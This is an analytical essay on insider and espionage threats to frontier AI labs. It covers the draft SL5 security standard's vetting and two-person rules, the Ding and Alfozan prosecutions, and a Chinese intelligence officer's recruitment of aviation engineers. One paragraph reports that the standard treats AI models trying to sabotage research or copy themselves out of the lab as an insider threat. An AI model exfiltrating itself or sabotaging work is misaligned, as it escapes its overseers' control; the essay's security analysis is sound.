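*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the highest security level, SL5, would require of a lab's staff. The standard is a first draft (version 0.1), and its detailed vetting rules are in a separate document. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of a decision to do so. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes insider security among the protections that should withstand the most capable states.

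The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance questionnaire. The lab also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level upwards, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they must also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the lab.

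Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Like an approval rule, the two-person requirement protects well against a lone insider but less well against a handler who has recruited two people at that level.

Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit on how quickly data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights, a control that does not depend on anybody's honesty. At a hypothetical limit of ten kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model over the network would take more than six years, whether one employee or ten made the attempt. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, so the lab still needs to control who can remove and decrypt the media. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought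 they would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough on its own. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list the need for government help as an open question. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum has since listed help with personnel vetting among the support that agencies may offer. The doubt matters because the standard assumes an adversary with a thousand experts and up to $1 billion, which could prepare an applicant specifically to pass a company's background check.

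The draft also treats AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct form of insider threat, although this version contains no measures designed only for them. It would be a particularly poor assumption that copies of a model are independent of each other, because they share the same weights and a fault in one is likely to be present in all of them.

### What labs promise

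These frameworks are advisory, and each lab sets the level it aims for in its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies commonly include capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks and so require new protections. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

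A promise to defend against a named group of attackers can therefore leave unclear which insiders it covers, and two labs could make the same promise but plan for different people. Under RAND's scheme, a commitment to resist "insider threats" at the third level would cover a senior researcher with a grievance. It would not necessarily cover the same researcher working for an intelligence service, because the service's resources belong to a higher level. A lab can remove the ambiguity by stating whether its commitment covers employees recruited by states, and whether it covers the few who can alter its security controls.

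Security staff at leading labs have encountered the more demanding model. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the draft standard. They caution that the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement, and having an employee on the list does not commit either company to the draft.

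### How common the independent model is

In a calculation with fifty employees, Nevo explicitly assumes that each decides independently. The frameworks also make this assumption, but mostly implicitly. It is strongest at the third level, where RAND describes the typical insider as a disgruntled employee with good access and few resources, and doesn't mention anyone outside the lab.

The assumption that an insider acts alone and out of grievance also persists where the adversary is a state. Thiergart and colleagues based their standard, including its requirement for an insider threat programme, on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue recommends using personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Those signs fit a lone insider with a grievance,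 but an employee who believes she is helping a journalist, or who was an agent before she applied, might be content at work and popular with her team.

Security planners do consider recruitment. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placement as separate vectors, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted operatives directly. Rules on reporting foreign contacts and travel also suggest that planners believe some insiders act with outside encouragement. Security planning generally treats insiders as separate individuals at the lower levels, but not at the higher ones.

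Planners who expect recruitment still tend to plan for one insider at a time. RAND's definitions give the size of an attacker's team, its budget and how long it works, but not how many of the lab's employees it may control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues aim to ensure that no single insider can reach a complete set of insights, but this aim does not address what several insiders could obtain together. A lab that followed these frameworks closely could be well prepared for one recruited employee and have no plan for a second. It could correct this with little extra effort by asking the team that tests its defences to play two employees working together instead of one.

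### Whether state-run insiders can wait

RAND generally advises labs to complete one level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. This is a reasonable argument for leaving state-run insiders out of the lower levels. A lab that cannot stop an angry engineer from copying the weights to a drive would gain little from soundproofing its meeting rooms. The levels are also cumulative, so a lab's work against ordinary insiders still counts when it later prepares for states.

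The higher levels could also harm the labs that adopt them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of employees' publications and social media at the fourth level and on-site housing at the fifth. A lab that imposed such rules too early might lose researchers to less restrictive competitors. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach it, with personnel security as a main area of work.

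The case for waiting is weaker when the threat is a person. A lab can replace its servers when it moves to a higher security level, but its employees stay. If an intelligence service places an agent in a lab at SL2, she may have years of good work and wide access by the time the lab reaches SL5. Repeated screening gives the lab more chances to find her, but she will have had time to prepare. The lab also cannot recover any methods she has already passed on.

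State recruitment also belongs among more routine operations than the rare ones SL5 is meant to stop. RAND's definition of OC4 covers standard operations that the most cyber-capable countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year. That figure includes every kind of operation and target, so it is not the rate of recruitment at AI labs, but it suggests that approaching a lab's employees would be routine for such a country. RAND also warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not compensate for weak protection against another, so if a lab has excellent network security, its employees may be the easiest way in.

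The frameworks partly allow for this. RAND accepts that a lab that needs to reach several levels within a few years should begin slow measures early, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend starting on personnel programmes well before they are needed. Cost is a strong reason to postpone shielded buildings and on-site housing, but a much weaker one to postpone measures that require only a new procedure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the reporting of relationships until the fourth level, yet a lab at any level could ask its staff to report unusual approaches from strangers of any nationality. In the invented campaign, a higher reporting rate sharply reduced the recruiter's chance of success. Drawing approvers at random also needs little more than a change to the approval software.

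## Cases and reported approaches at AI companies

Few of the incidents on which the frameworks are based involved AI companies. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have since charged two engineers, Linwei Ding of Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, over their conduct at work. Prosecutors linked both men to foreign states, but no court has found that a state directed either man. A judge overturned the espionage part of Ding's conviction, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of eavesdropping.

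### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying files three years later. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the computing systems on which Google trains and runs large AI models, including its own processors, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The stolen secrets did not include model weights. To profit from this knowledge, Ding would need money to build a supercomputer, and he spent much of 2023 seeking it.

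The timeline below combines the department's account with that of Mint, an Indian business newspaper.

| Date | At Google | Outside Google |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Begins uploading files | |
| About June 2022 | Continues uploading | Discusses becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company |
| Late 2022 | Continues uploading | Visits Rongshu in China and joins its meetings with investors |
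| Early 2023 | Stops uploading in about April | Sets up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and acts as its chief executive |
| November 2023 | Still employed | Circulates a document proposing to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform |
| Late 2023 | Still employed | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloads the files to his own computer and resigns within two weeks | |

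Ding did not tell Google about either company. Mint reports that prosecutors also alleged he had an intern use his Google identification card several times while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would appear to be at the office. The intern may have thought this was a harmless favour. Approval rules rely on colleagues to refuse improper requests, but a colleague who doesn't recognise a request as improper may help a thief unknowingly.

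A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 it replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News Service reports that Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the statute does not require government sponsorship or coordination. A conviction for economic espionage would therefore not have shown that Ding had a handler.

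In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. To show that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, prosecutors relied on his presentations to investors, in which he cited national policies on AI, and on his application to the Shanghai programme, in which he said he would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with a supercomputer and custom chips.

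In June, Chhabria rejected Ding's request for a new trial but postponed deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he threw out the seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that no rational jury could conclude beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

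In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. At the sentencing the judge called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", but Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026) quotes his August ruling as calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions may be fair. Ding copied files for almost a year, but his lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was by then defunct.

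The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026). The executive branch imposes sanctions, so they add no judicial finding about whom he meant to benefit.

### What the dates imply about Ding

A state-incentivised insider steals in response to a state's offer, so he must have the offer in mind when he takes the material. Hollis, the invented engineer, found a talent programme and then copied her lab's method to strengthen her application. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme at least six months after his last known upload. His application shows what he hoped to do with Google's technology late in 2023, but it is weak evidence of why he began copying files in May 2022.

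The state's offer may still have influenced him earlier. Chinese talent programmes existed before he applied to one, and he could already have known about them. Government support for AI can also make private investors more willing to fund a Chinese start-up, so a state may encourage a theft even if the thief never applies to it for support. These suspicions are reasonable, but prosecutors did not prove either of them beyond a reasonable doubt.

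On the evidence Chhabria accepted, Ding was a lone insider with a commercial motive when he uploaded the files. By the end of 2023 he resembled a state-incentivised insider, because he was asking a state programme to support a company whose plan depended on Google's technology. He was still a Google employee that December, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. An insider can evidently change from one type to the other between taking the material and using it.

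It is less clear whether the prospect of a job prompted the thefts. The Justice Department says the uploads began around May 2022 and the discussions with Rongshu around June, but Reuters reports that, according to prosecutors, the company was courting Ding when the thefts began. The Justice Department's dates are approximate and only a month apart, so they can't establish whether Rongshu's interest gave Ding a reason to copy the files or he took them first and then used what he knew to attract the company.

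Ding's uploads crossed Google's network, so the company could have detected them regardless of his motive. His motive would matter more to investigators deciding whether to look beyond his accounts and partners.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

In late September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. According to the Justice Department, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* (2026), the device had been there since about 28 September, two days before staff found it, and was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster citing the Financial Times, reports that a routine check revealed it. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the device as a thumb-sized circuit board with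 a microphone and a memory card.

OpenAI examined the recorder, identified the employee it believed responsible and contacted the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The company dismissed him the same day. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, had worked for OpenAI since July 2025. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), he earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in equity, so financial need would be a surprising motive if the allegations are true.

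Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. Prosecutors have made much broader allegations in arguing over bail, but these are not additional charges.

CBS News reports that prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a voice-activated recorder that would allow live listening and encrypt its contents. They say his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. They also cite notes suggesting he planned to retrieve the devices before he left the company.

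In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September. He had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and used AI to transcribe some of them, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors said he also seemed to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that he had a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

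The reported dates are hard to reconcile. Recordings made throughout September would mostly predate a device installed on the 28th. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) also dates security footage of Alfozan planting a recorder to 5 October, several days after staff had reportedly found one. There may have been more than one recorder or installation, or some dates may be wrong.

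The alleged Saudi connection is based mainly on messages and searches. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family encouraged Alfozan over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares had vested. Antena 3 also reports allegations that he was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in August and September. He allegedly used OpenAI's Codex tool to look for information about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

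Such contact may not have been secret. Alfozan was an investment partner at a Riyadh fund, and the Financial Times had reported that Alswaha attended a round-table discussion Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Alfozan's lawyers say that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They portray him as an over-curious tinkerer with no malicious intent. Prosecutors also pointed to electronic devices in his home, but his lawyers say these monitor heat, water use and the family cat's litter box (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, 2026).

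The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Prosecutors described him as days away from fleeing because he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation so that the family could spend his parental leave there (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). After the arrest, a Saudi military official booked an earlier flight for the defendant's wife and son. Metz and Mekelburg add that the official, a naval officer, was the wife's brother-in-law. That relationship makes the booking look much less like state assistance, but it does not explain why the Saudi consulate had also booked them a flight.

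Prosecutors have been cautious about calling the case espionage. In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). About a week later, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Having such material does not prove that he stole it for a state, and prosecutors had not added a theft charge.

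Alfozan's bail has depended on how strong the Saudi connection appears. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release him, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bond, which would have left him little to lose by fleeing. At a hearing in November, Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence supporting a more serious charge. Tse released him on a $1 million bond after a hearing on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" at that point. Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and pay half the bond himself, with three friends guaranteeing the rest.

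The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer answered that he had followed every condition and was unlikely to flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* (2026), which cites Fortune. This is reassuring about its computer systems, but a recorder can capture research results and plans without touching those systems. Prosecutors say discussions in the room often covered proprietary research and technical progress as well as dealings with governments and other companies.

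A conviction would establish that Alfozan intercepted conversations, but not whom the recordings were for, if anyone. Someone could intercept conversations out of private curiosity, in the hope of becoming more valuable to a future employer, or on an official's instructions. Evidence of instructions, payments or delivery would help distinguish these explanations. The reported filings describe uploads to a file-sharing service but no delivery of recordings to a Saudi official.

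The type of device matters for defenders whatever the verdict, because this recorder was a small circuit board of a kind that a competent engineer can program alone. A lab that associates hidden microphones with intelligence services could postpone its protection against them until it plans for states. A routine search of meeting rooms can find such a recorder regardless of who planted it, whereas restrictions on copying weights would not protect against it.

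### Engineers who move to competitors

Companies, as well as foreign states, can benefit when knowledge leaves an AI company. The Wall Street Journal, republished in Mint, reports that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files to their new jobs. xAI has made a similar claim in a lawsuit against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself, and that case failed. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI revised its complaint in March, concentrating partly on how OpenAI hired an engineer named Xuechen Li. Lin considered the conduct that xAI described, such as asking Li about past projects and assessing where he would fit best, a "routine" part of hiring, according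 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

In June she dismissed the suit again and did not allow xAI to revise it further. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (2026), she concluded that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li or anyone else had taken files.

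A common cause, such as a recruitment drive or dissatisfaction with xAI, may well have prompted several of the eight departures to one competitor, but people can leave together without stealing anything. An investigator who finds a cluster of departures, or several employees with the same outside contact, has reason to ask further questions. The cluster alone does not show that the new employer wanted secrets, and investigators should be equally cautious when the outside organisation is a state.

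A competitor can also obtain much of what it wants without encouraging theft, by hiring a researcher for her general skill and letting her apply what she has learned. Neither party may be sure which of her knowledge is general skill and which is a former employer's secret. A state-funded company could recruit in the same way. The xAI dispute therefore suggests how difficult it may be to prove that a foreign company, or the government behind it, knowingly sought a lab's methods.

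### Training scenarios and real approaches

The Wall Street Journal's article opens with a scenario that OpenAI presents to employees in security training. A stranger brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee, asks about the employee's work, and turns out to be a spy. The Journal does not report that this happened.

People familiar with the training told the Journal that OpenAI warns employees about outsiders who might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. To illustrate what an AI researcher might encounter, the trainers tell a supposedly true story about a US diplomat in Russia. When he turned away a woman sent to his hotel room, a foreign espionage operation sent another woman and then a young man.

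OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about espionage. These precautions are good evidence that the companies take recruitment and eavesdropping seriously, but not of how often either occurs, since a company may sensibly train staff for something it has never experienced.

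Prosecutors in the two criminal cases describe much more ordinary approaches. Rongshu discussed a senior job with Ding, and a Saudi royal allegedly encouraged Alfozan to join an AI venture. Nobody has shown that either approach included a request for stolen information. An employee who has learned to be wary of inquisitive strangers might not think to report a job offer from an acquaintance.

Companies could ask staff to report job offers that come with requests for internal documents, questions about unpublished methods or an invitation to work secretly while still employed. Asking them to report every offer would be impractical because people in the industry often change employers. The narrower rule might have covered Rongshu's approach to Ding, who joined its investor meetings while still at Google, though someone already copying files might well have ignored it. It would be more useful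 for colleagues who received similar offers and had nothing to hide.

### Claims about undiscovered spies

Discovering one insider at a lab would imply half a dozen others there only under very strong assumptions. In the invented lab with 200 employees, it implies an average of about 0.1 others in the independent model and 0.6 in the campaign model. Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He may have meant the whole industry, where the number is unknown. Security consultants see incidents that never reach the press, but they also benefit when companies worry about insiders.

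Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a podcast interview in October 2026 that China already had spies at both companies. When the interviewer asked how sure he was, he said 90%. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to an Antena 3 report citing the South China Morning Post.

Coxon's number is less extraordinary than it sounds. Suppose the two companies had 5,000 employees between them, an invented figure, and each employee had the same independent chance of being a spy. A chance of about 0.00046, or one in 2,200, would be enough to make the chance of at least one spy 90%. In the campaign model, the chance that there is a spy cannot exceed the chance that the state has tried to recruit or place one, so Coxon would have to be at least 90% sure of an attempt and confident that it had succeeded. Neither calculation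 covers whether a spy would have access to anything valuable.

Coxon's number is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it in the reported exchange. He had spent three years on the early stages of training AI models, which may have given him a good sense of what a spy could steal, but not necessarily of who was stealing it. He also used the claim to support his broader argument that a lead over China gives the United States little advantage, because China could steal its advances and catch up at any time. Triolo offered no competing estimate in his reported reply, so the probability remains uncertain.

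Vague accusations of spying also do harm, because they may put many people under suspicion without identifying any conduct that a lab could investigate. The same report cites an estimate by MacroPolo, a think tank, that researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States. That share indicates how many people could be suspected, but it is not evidence that any of them works for a state.

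### Who gets caught and who gets charged

Ding left digital evidence at work by copying files across Google's network, and prosecutors say Alfozan left physical evidence, a recorder in a room that OpenAI staff could search. Known cases probably overrepresent such traceable methods and may underrepresent recruits whose handlers are experienced enough to warn them against copying and recording.

Prosecutors then choose which discoveries to bring to court. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding with economic espionage had another country been involved, but indicated that he would probably let the charges proceed. His doubt is a reason for caution in using criminal cases to compare countries, though it does not establish that the prosecutors were biased. If investigators look harder for links to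 one state, they will find more of them, even if other states recruit just as often.

So few cases also place almost no upper limit on how common state direction is. Suppose that neither Ding nor Alfozan acted under a state's direction, which is unproven for Alfozan, and that they are a random sample of the insiders AI companies catch. Even if 78% of such insiders were state-directed, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of two (0.22 × 0.22). The sample is not random, so the cases support even less than this weak limit. They cannot show that lone insiders are typical, and they cannot support Watt's figure of half a dozen.

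A sponsor's involvement may also remain unproven because the evidence is abroad or because an intelligence agency does not want to reveal how it got the evidence. Yet prosecutors can sometimes find a payment or an official contact that they are willing to present in court. They did so when they charged two Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

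## Court records of state-run recruitment in other industries

Prosecutors had much fuller evidence of a state's involvement when they tried Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), in Cincinnati in 2021. Xu recruited people who worked for foreign aviation companies, and the FBI obtained nearly a decade of backups from his phone. The backups contained a diary in which Xu recorded whom he met and sometimes how much he paid, FBI agent Bradley Hull said in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). In most insider cases, investigators start with the employee and may never identify a recruiter. The evidence against Xu came largely from his own records, so it covers parts of a recruitment campaign that a company would rarely see.

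A jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2024. In November 2024, President Biden granted him clemency to secure the release of Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The Justice Department's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) cites the national interest as the reason, so his early release casts no doubt on the verdict. After Xu's arrest, China accused the United States of "making something out of thin air", according to SpaceWar's *US court convicts Chinese intelligence agent of economic espionage*. After the exchange, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called the three returned citizens "wrongfully detained", TRT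 World (2024) reported.

### A paid talk in Nanjing

In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international exchange office at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Chen invited him to give a talk on composite materials in aircraft engines and offered to pay his travel costs, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024). The engineer specialised in GE's composite fan blades. No other company had been able to duplicate the fan module that uses them, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The engineer agreed to speak in May, when he would already be in China to see his family.

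The engineer warned Chen that an agreement with GE barred him from sharing its proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he downloaded five confidential training files without permission and saved them on his own computer. He had broken GE's rules before he met an intelligence officer or was asked for anything secret.

In Nanjing, Chen introduced the engineer to Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology. After the talk, Chen gave the engineer $3,500 for his expenses and presentation. The engineer understood that the money had come from Xu, who invited him to return whenever he liked.

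The association's name gave Xu an ordinary reason to meet foreign engineers. His use of it does not show that the association's real staff knew what he was doing, let alone that an engineer who dealt with them was helping a spy. A fake consultancy would work equally well for a recruiter, because it also gives a stranger a reason to pay for expertise.

A sizeable organisation supported the host. Davis describes how, before each visit, Xu told aviation experts from the university and state-owned companies which technology he wanted. The experts met the foreign guest, then assessed what he had provided and what Xu should ask for next. The Justice Department adds that Xu worked with other MSS officers to hack or copy guests' computers in their hotel rooms while colleagues took the guests to dinner. A visitor could therefore have data stolen from his laptop even if he was careful in his talk and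 was never recruited.

### How the FBI shaped the evidence

In November 2017, the FBI interviewed the engineer for nearly eight hours. He eventually admitted wrongdoing and agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. From then on, he wrote to Xu under FBI direction. Hull compared the agents' scripts, in English and Mandarin, to a choose-your-own-adventure book. Agents had read in Xu's diary that he disliked his supervisor, so they had the engineer complain about a difficult boss of his own.

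Xu's requests grew over the next three months. In January 2018 he asked for information on system specifications and the design process, and the engineer emailed him a two-page GE document that carried a warning against disclosure. In February Xu asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer. A defence lawyer said at the trial that GE fabricated one (WCPO, *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy*, 2021). Xu then asked the engineer to copy the files to a separate drive and then bring the computer to Europe. According to Hull, the MSS intended to take the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

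Hull's team moved the meeting to Brussels because Belgium had agreed to help and has a similar law on economic espionage. Hull said Xu was furious because he had his government's permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Belgium. He went anyway, and Belgian police arrested him on 1 April 2018. He had $7,000 in envelopes, a set of blank memory cards and an empty hard drive.

Xu's lawyers argued that the FBI had trapped him and that he had wanted only public information. In the first version of the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Xu* (2024), Davis listed the evidence against the second claim, all of it precautions that Xu would not have needed to collect public information. He had told the engineer not to send sensitive material from his GE email account, asked him to pick a meeting place where colleagues would not see him, and invented a cover story for his own trip.

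The messages are less reliable evidence of how quickly recruitment normally proceeds. The FBI had the engineer renew the contact and supply a marked document, which would have encouraged any recruiter. Without the FBI's involvement, the engineer might never have gone back, or Xu might have spent years on further talks. The prosecution's expert witness, retired CIA counterintelligence chief James Olson, told the jury that all intelligence services recruit through the same step-by-step process. His testimony supports Nevo's description of gradual recruitment and suggests that the method is not peculiar to China.

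GE's vice president for cyber security testified that the FBI had alerted the company to a possible breach. GE had not discovered the engineer's trip on its own, and the FBI won't discuss how it first noticed Xu. A company that relied on its download logs might have found the five training files, but they would not have revealed the trip to Nanjing.

### Engineers at other companies

Besides GE, Davis names targets of Xu's at Honeywell, Boeing, the French engine maker Safran and Stork Fokker. Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell in Phoenix, had spoken at the same Nanjing university years earlier, at the invitation of the head of a helicopter laboratory. Over time he heard less from the laboratory and more from a man with a vague administrative job who called himself Little Zha, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Spy Wanted GE's Secrets, But the US Got China's Instead* (2022). FBI agents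 believed that a man Gau had worked with on those early trips was Xu's superior and later passed Gau on to Xu.

In 2017 Xu paid for Gau's flight and gave him $5,000 in cash for a talk on the auxiliary power units of older aircraft. Gau emailed his slides in advance, and he admitted at Xu's trial that they contained some proprietary data. By then he had pleaded guilty to exporting items without a licence. His first invitation may have been genuine, and it is hard to say on which trip he became a source.

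Xu emailed a Boeing IT employee in 2015 and again in 2016, offering to pay for the employee's yearly visit to his father in China in return for information about Boeing. The employee refused, according to WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack*.

Two acceptances and one refusal do not show how often people say yes. Prosecutors chose witnesses who could prove a conspiracy, so someone who ignored an email from Qu Hui was unlikely to be called. Xu's devices held more than 2,000 contacts, but Hull said that they were a mixture of foreign sources and people in China's own aviation industry. Even with the recruiter's diary, the public record does not contain the number of people approached or the share who accepted, which are the most important inputs to the campaign model.

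The spread of targets does suggest a correction to that model, which assumed a single lab whose security team could notice if several employees reported the same stranger. Suppose a recruiter approaches two people at each of ten companies. All 20 refuse, and each has a 30% chance of reporting the approach. Any given company has only a 9% chance of receiving two reports, but if the companies pool their reports, the chance of at least two is over 99%. Frontier labs compete for the same staff and rarely share such information, but they could share a recruiter's alias and cover story without revealing how they train their models.

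Because Xu coordinated his sources, one arrest could also expose others, whereas a lone insider's arrest would not have endangered anyone else. After Xu's arrest, investigators found a recording on his phone that led them to Gau, who worked for a different company in a different state.

Davis notes that Xu generally chose people with connections to China. This was practical, since a shared language makes conversation easier and a family visit provides a reason to travel. It also skews the record of who gets caught toward people with such connections. Suppose that 40 of the 200 employees in the invented lab have ties to the recruiting state, and that the recruiter approaches only 20 of them. Suppose also that every employee at the lab would accept with the same 5% probability. All his recruits will then have ties to that state, although people with those ties are no more willing than their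 colleagues. On average, 19 of the 20 will have turned him down, and the lab would lose their help if it treated them as suspects.

### Ji Chaoqun, who researched the targets

The MSS also used a student with no access to any company's secrets. *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (St. Eve, 2024), another appeals court opinion, describes how the MSS officer Zha Rong met Ji at a careers fair in January 2013, during Ji's last year at university in China, and asked whether he wanted to join a "confidential unit". The MSS paid for Ji's flight to Chicago that August, where he began a graduate degree in electrical engineering. He met Xu on a visit home in December. Ji's phone held photographs of stacks of $100 bills, an MSS registration form with his name on it and a manual on how to answer questions from the FBI.

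In August 2015 Xu asked Ji to buy background reports on eight scientists who worked on aviation technology in the United States, most of them born in China or Taiwan. Xu named three credit report companies that sold them. Ji opened an email account under an alias, bought the reports and sent them in an encrypted file with the subject line "Midterm test questions". He did the same for a ninth person a few weeks later, and Xu paid him $1,000. The Justice Department says that the MSS hoped to recruit all nine.

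In the campaign model, a recruiter who could identify the most susceptible employees had a large advantage. A background report is a first step toward identifying them, though nothing in Ji's case shows that the reports predicted how anyone would respond to recruitment. All of this research took place outside the scientists' companies, so company monitoring could not have detected it.

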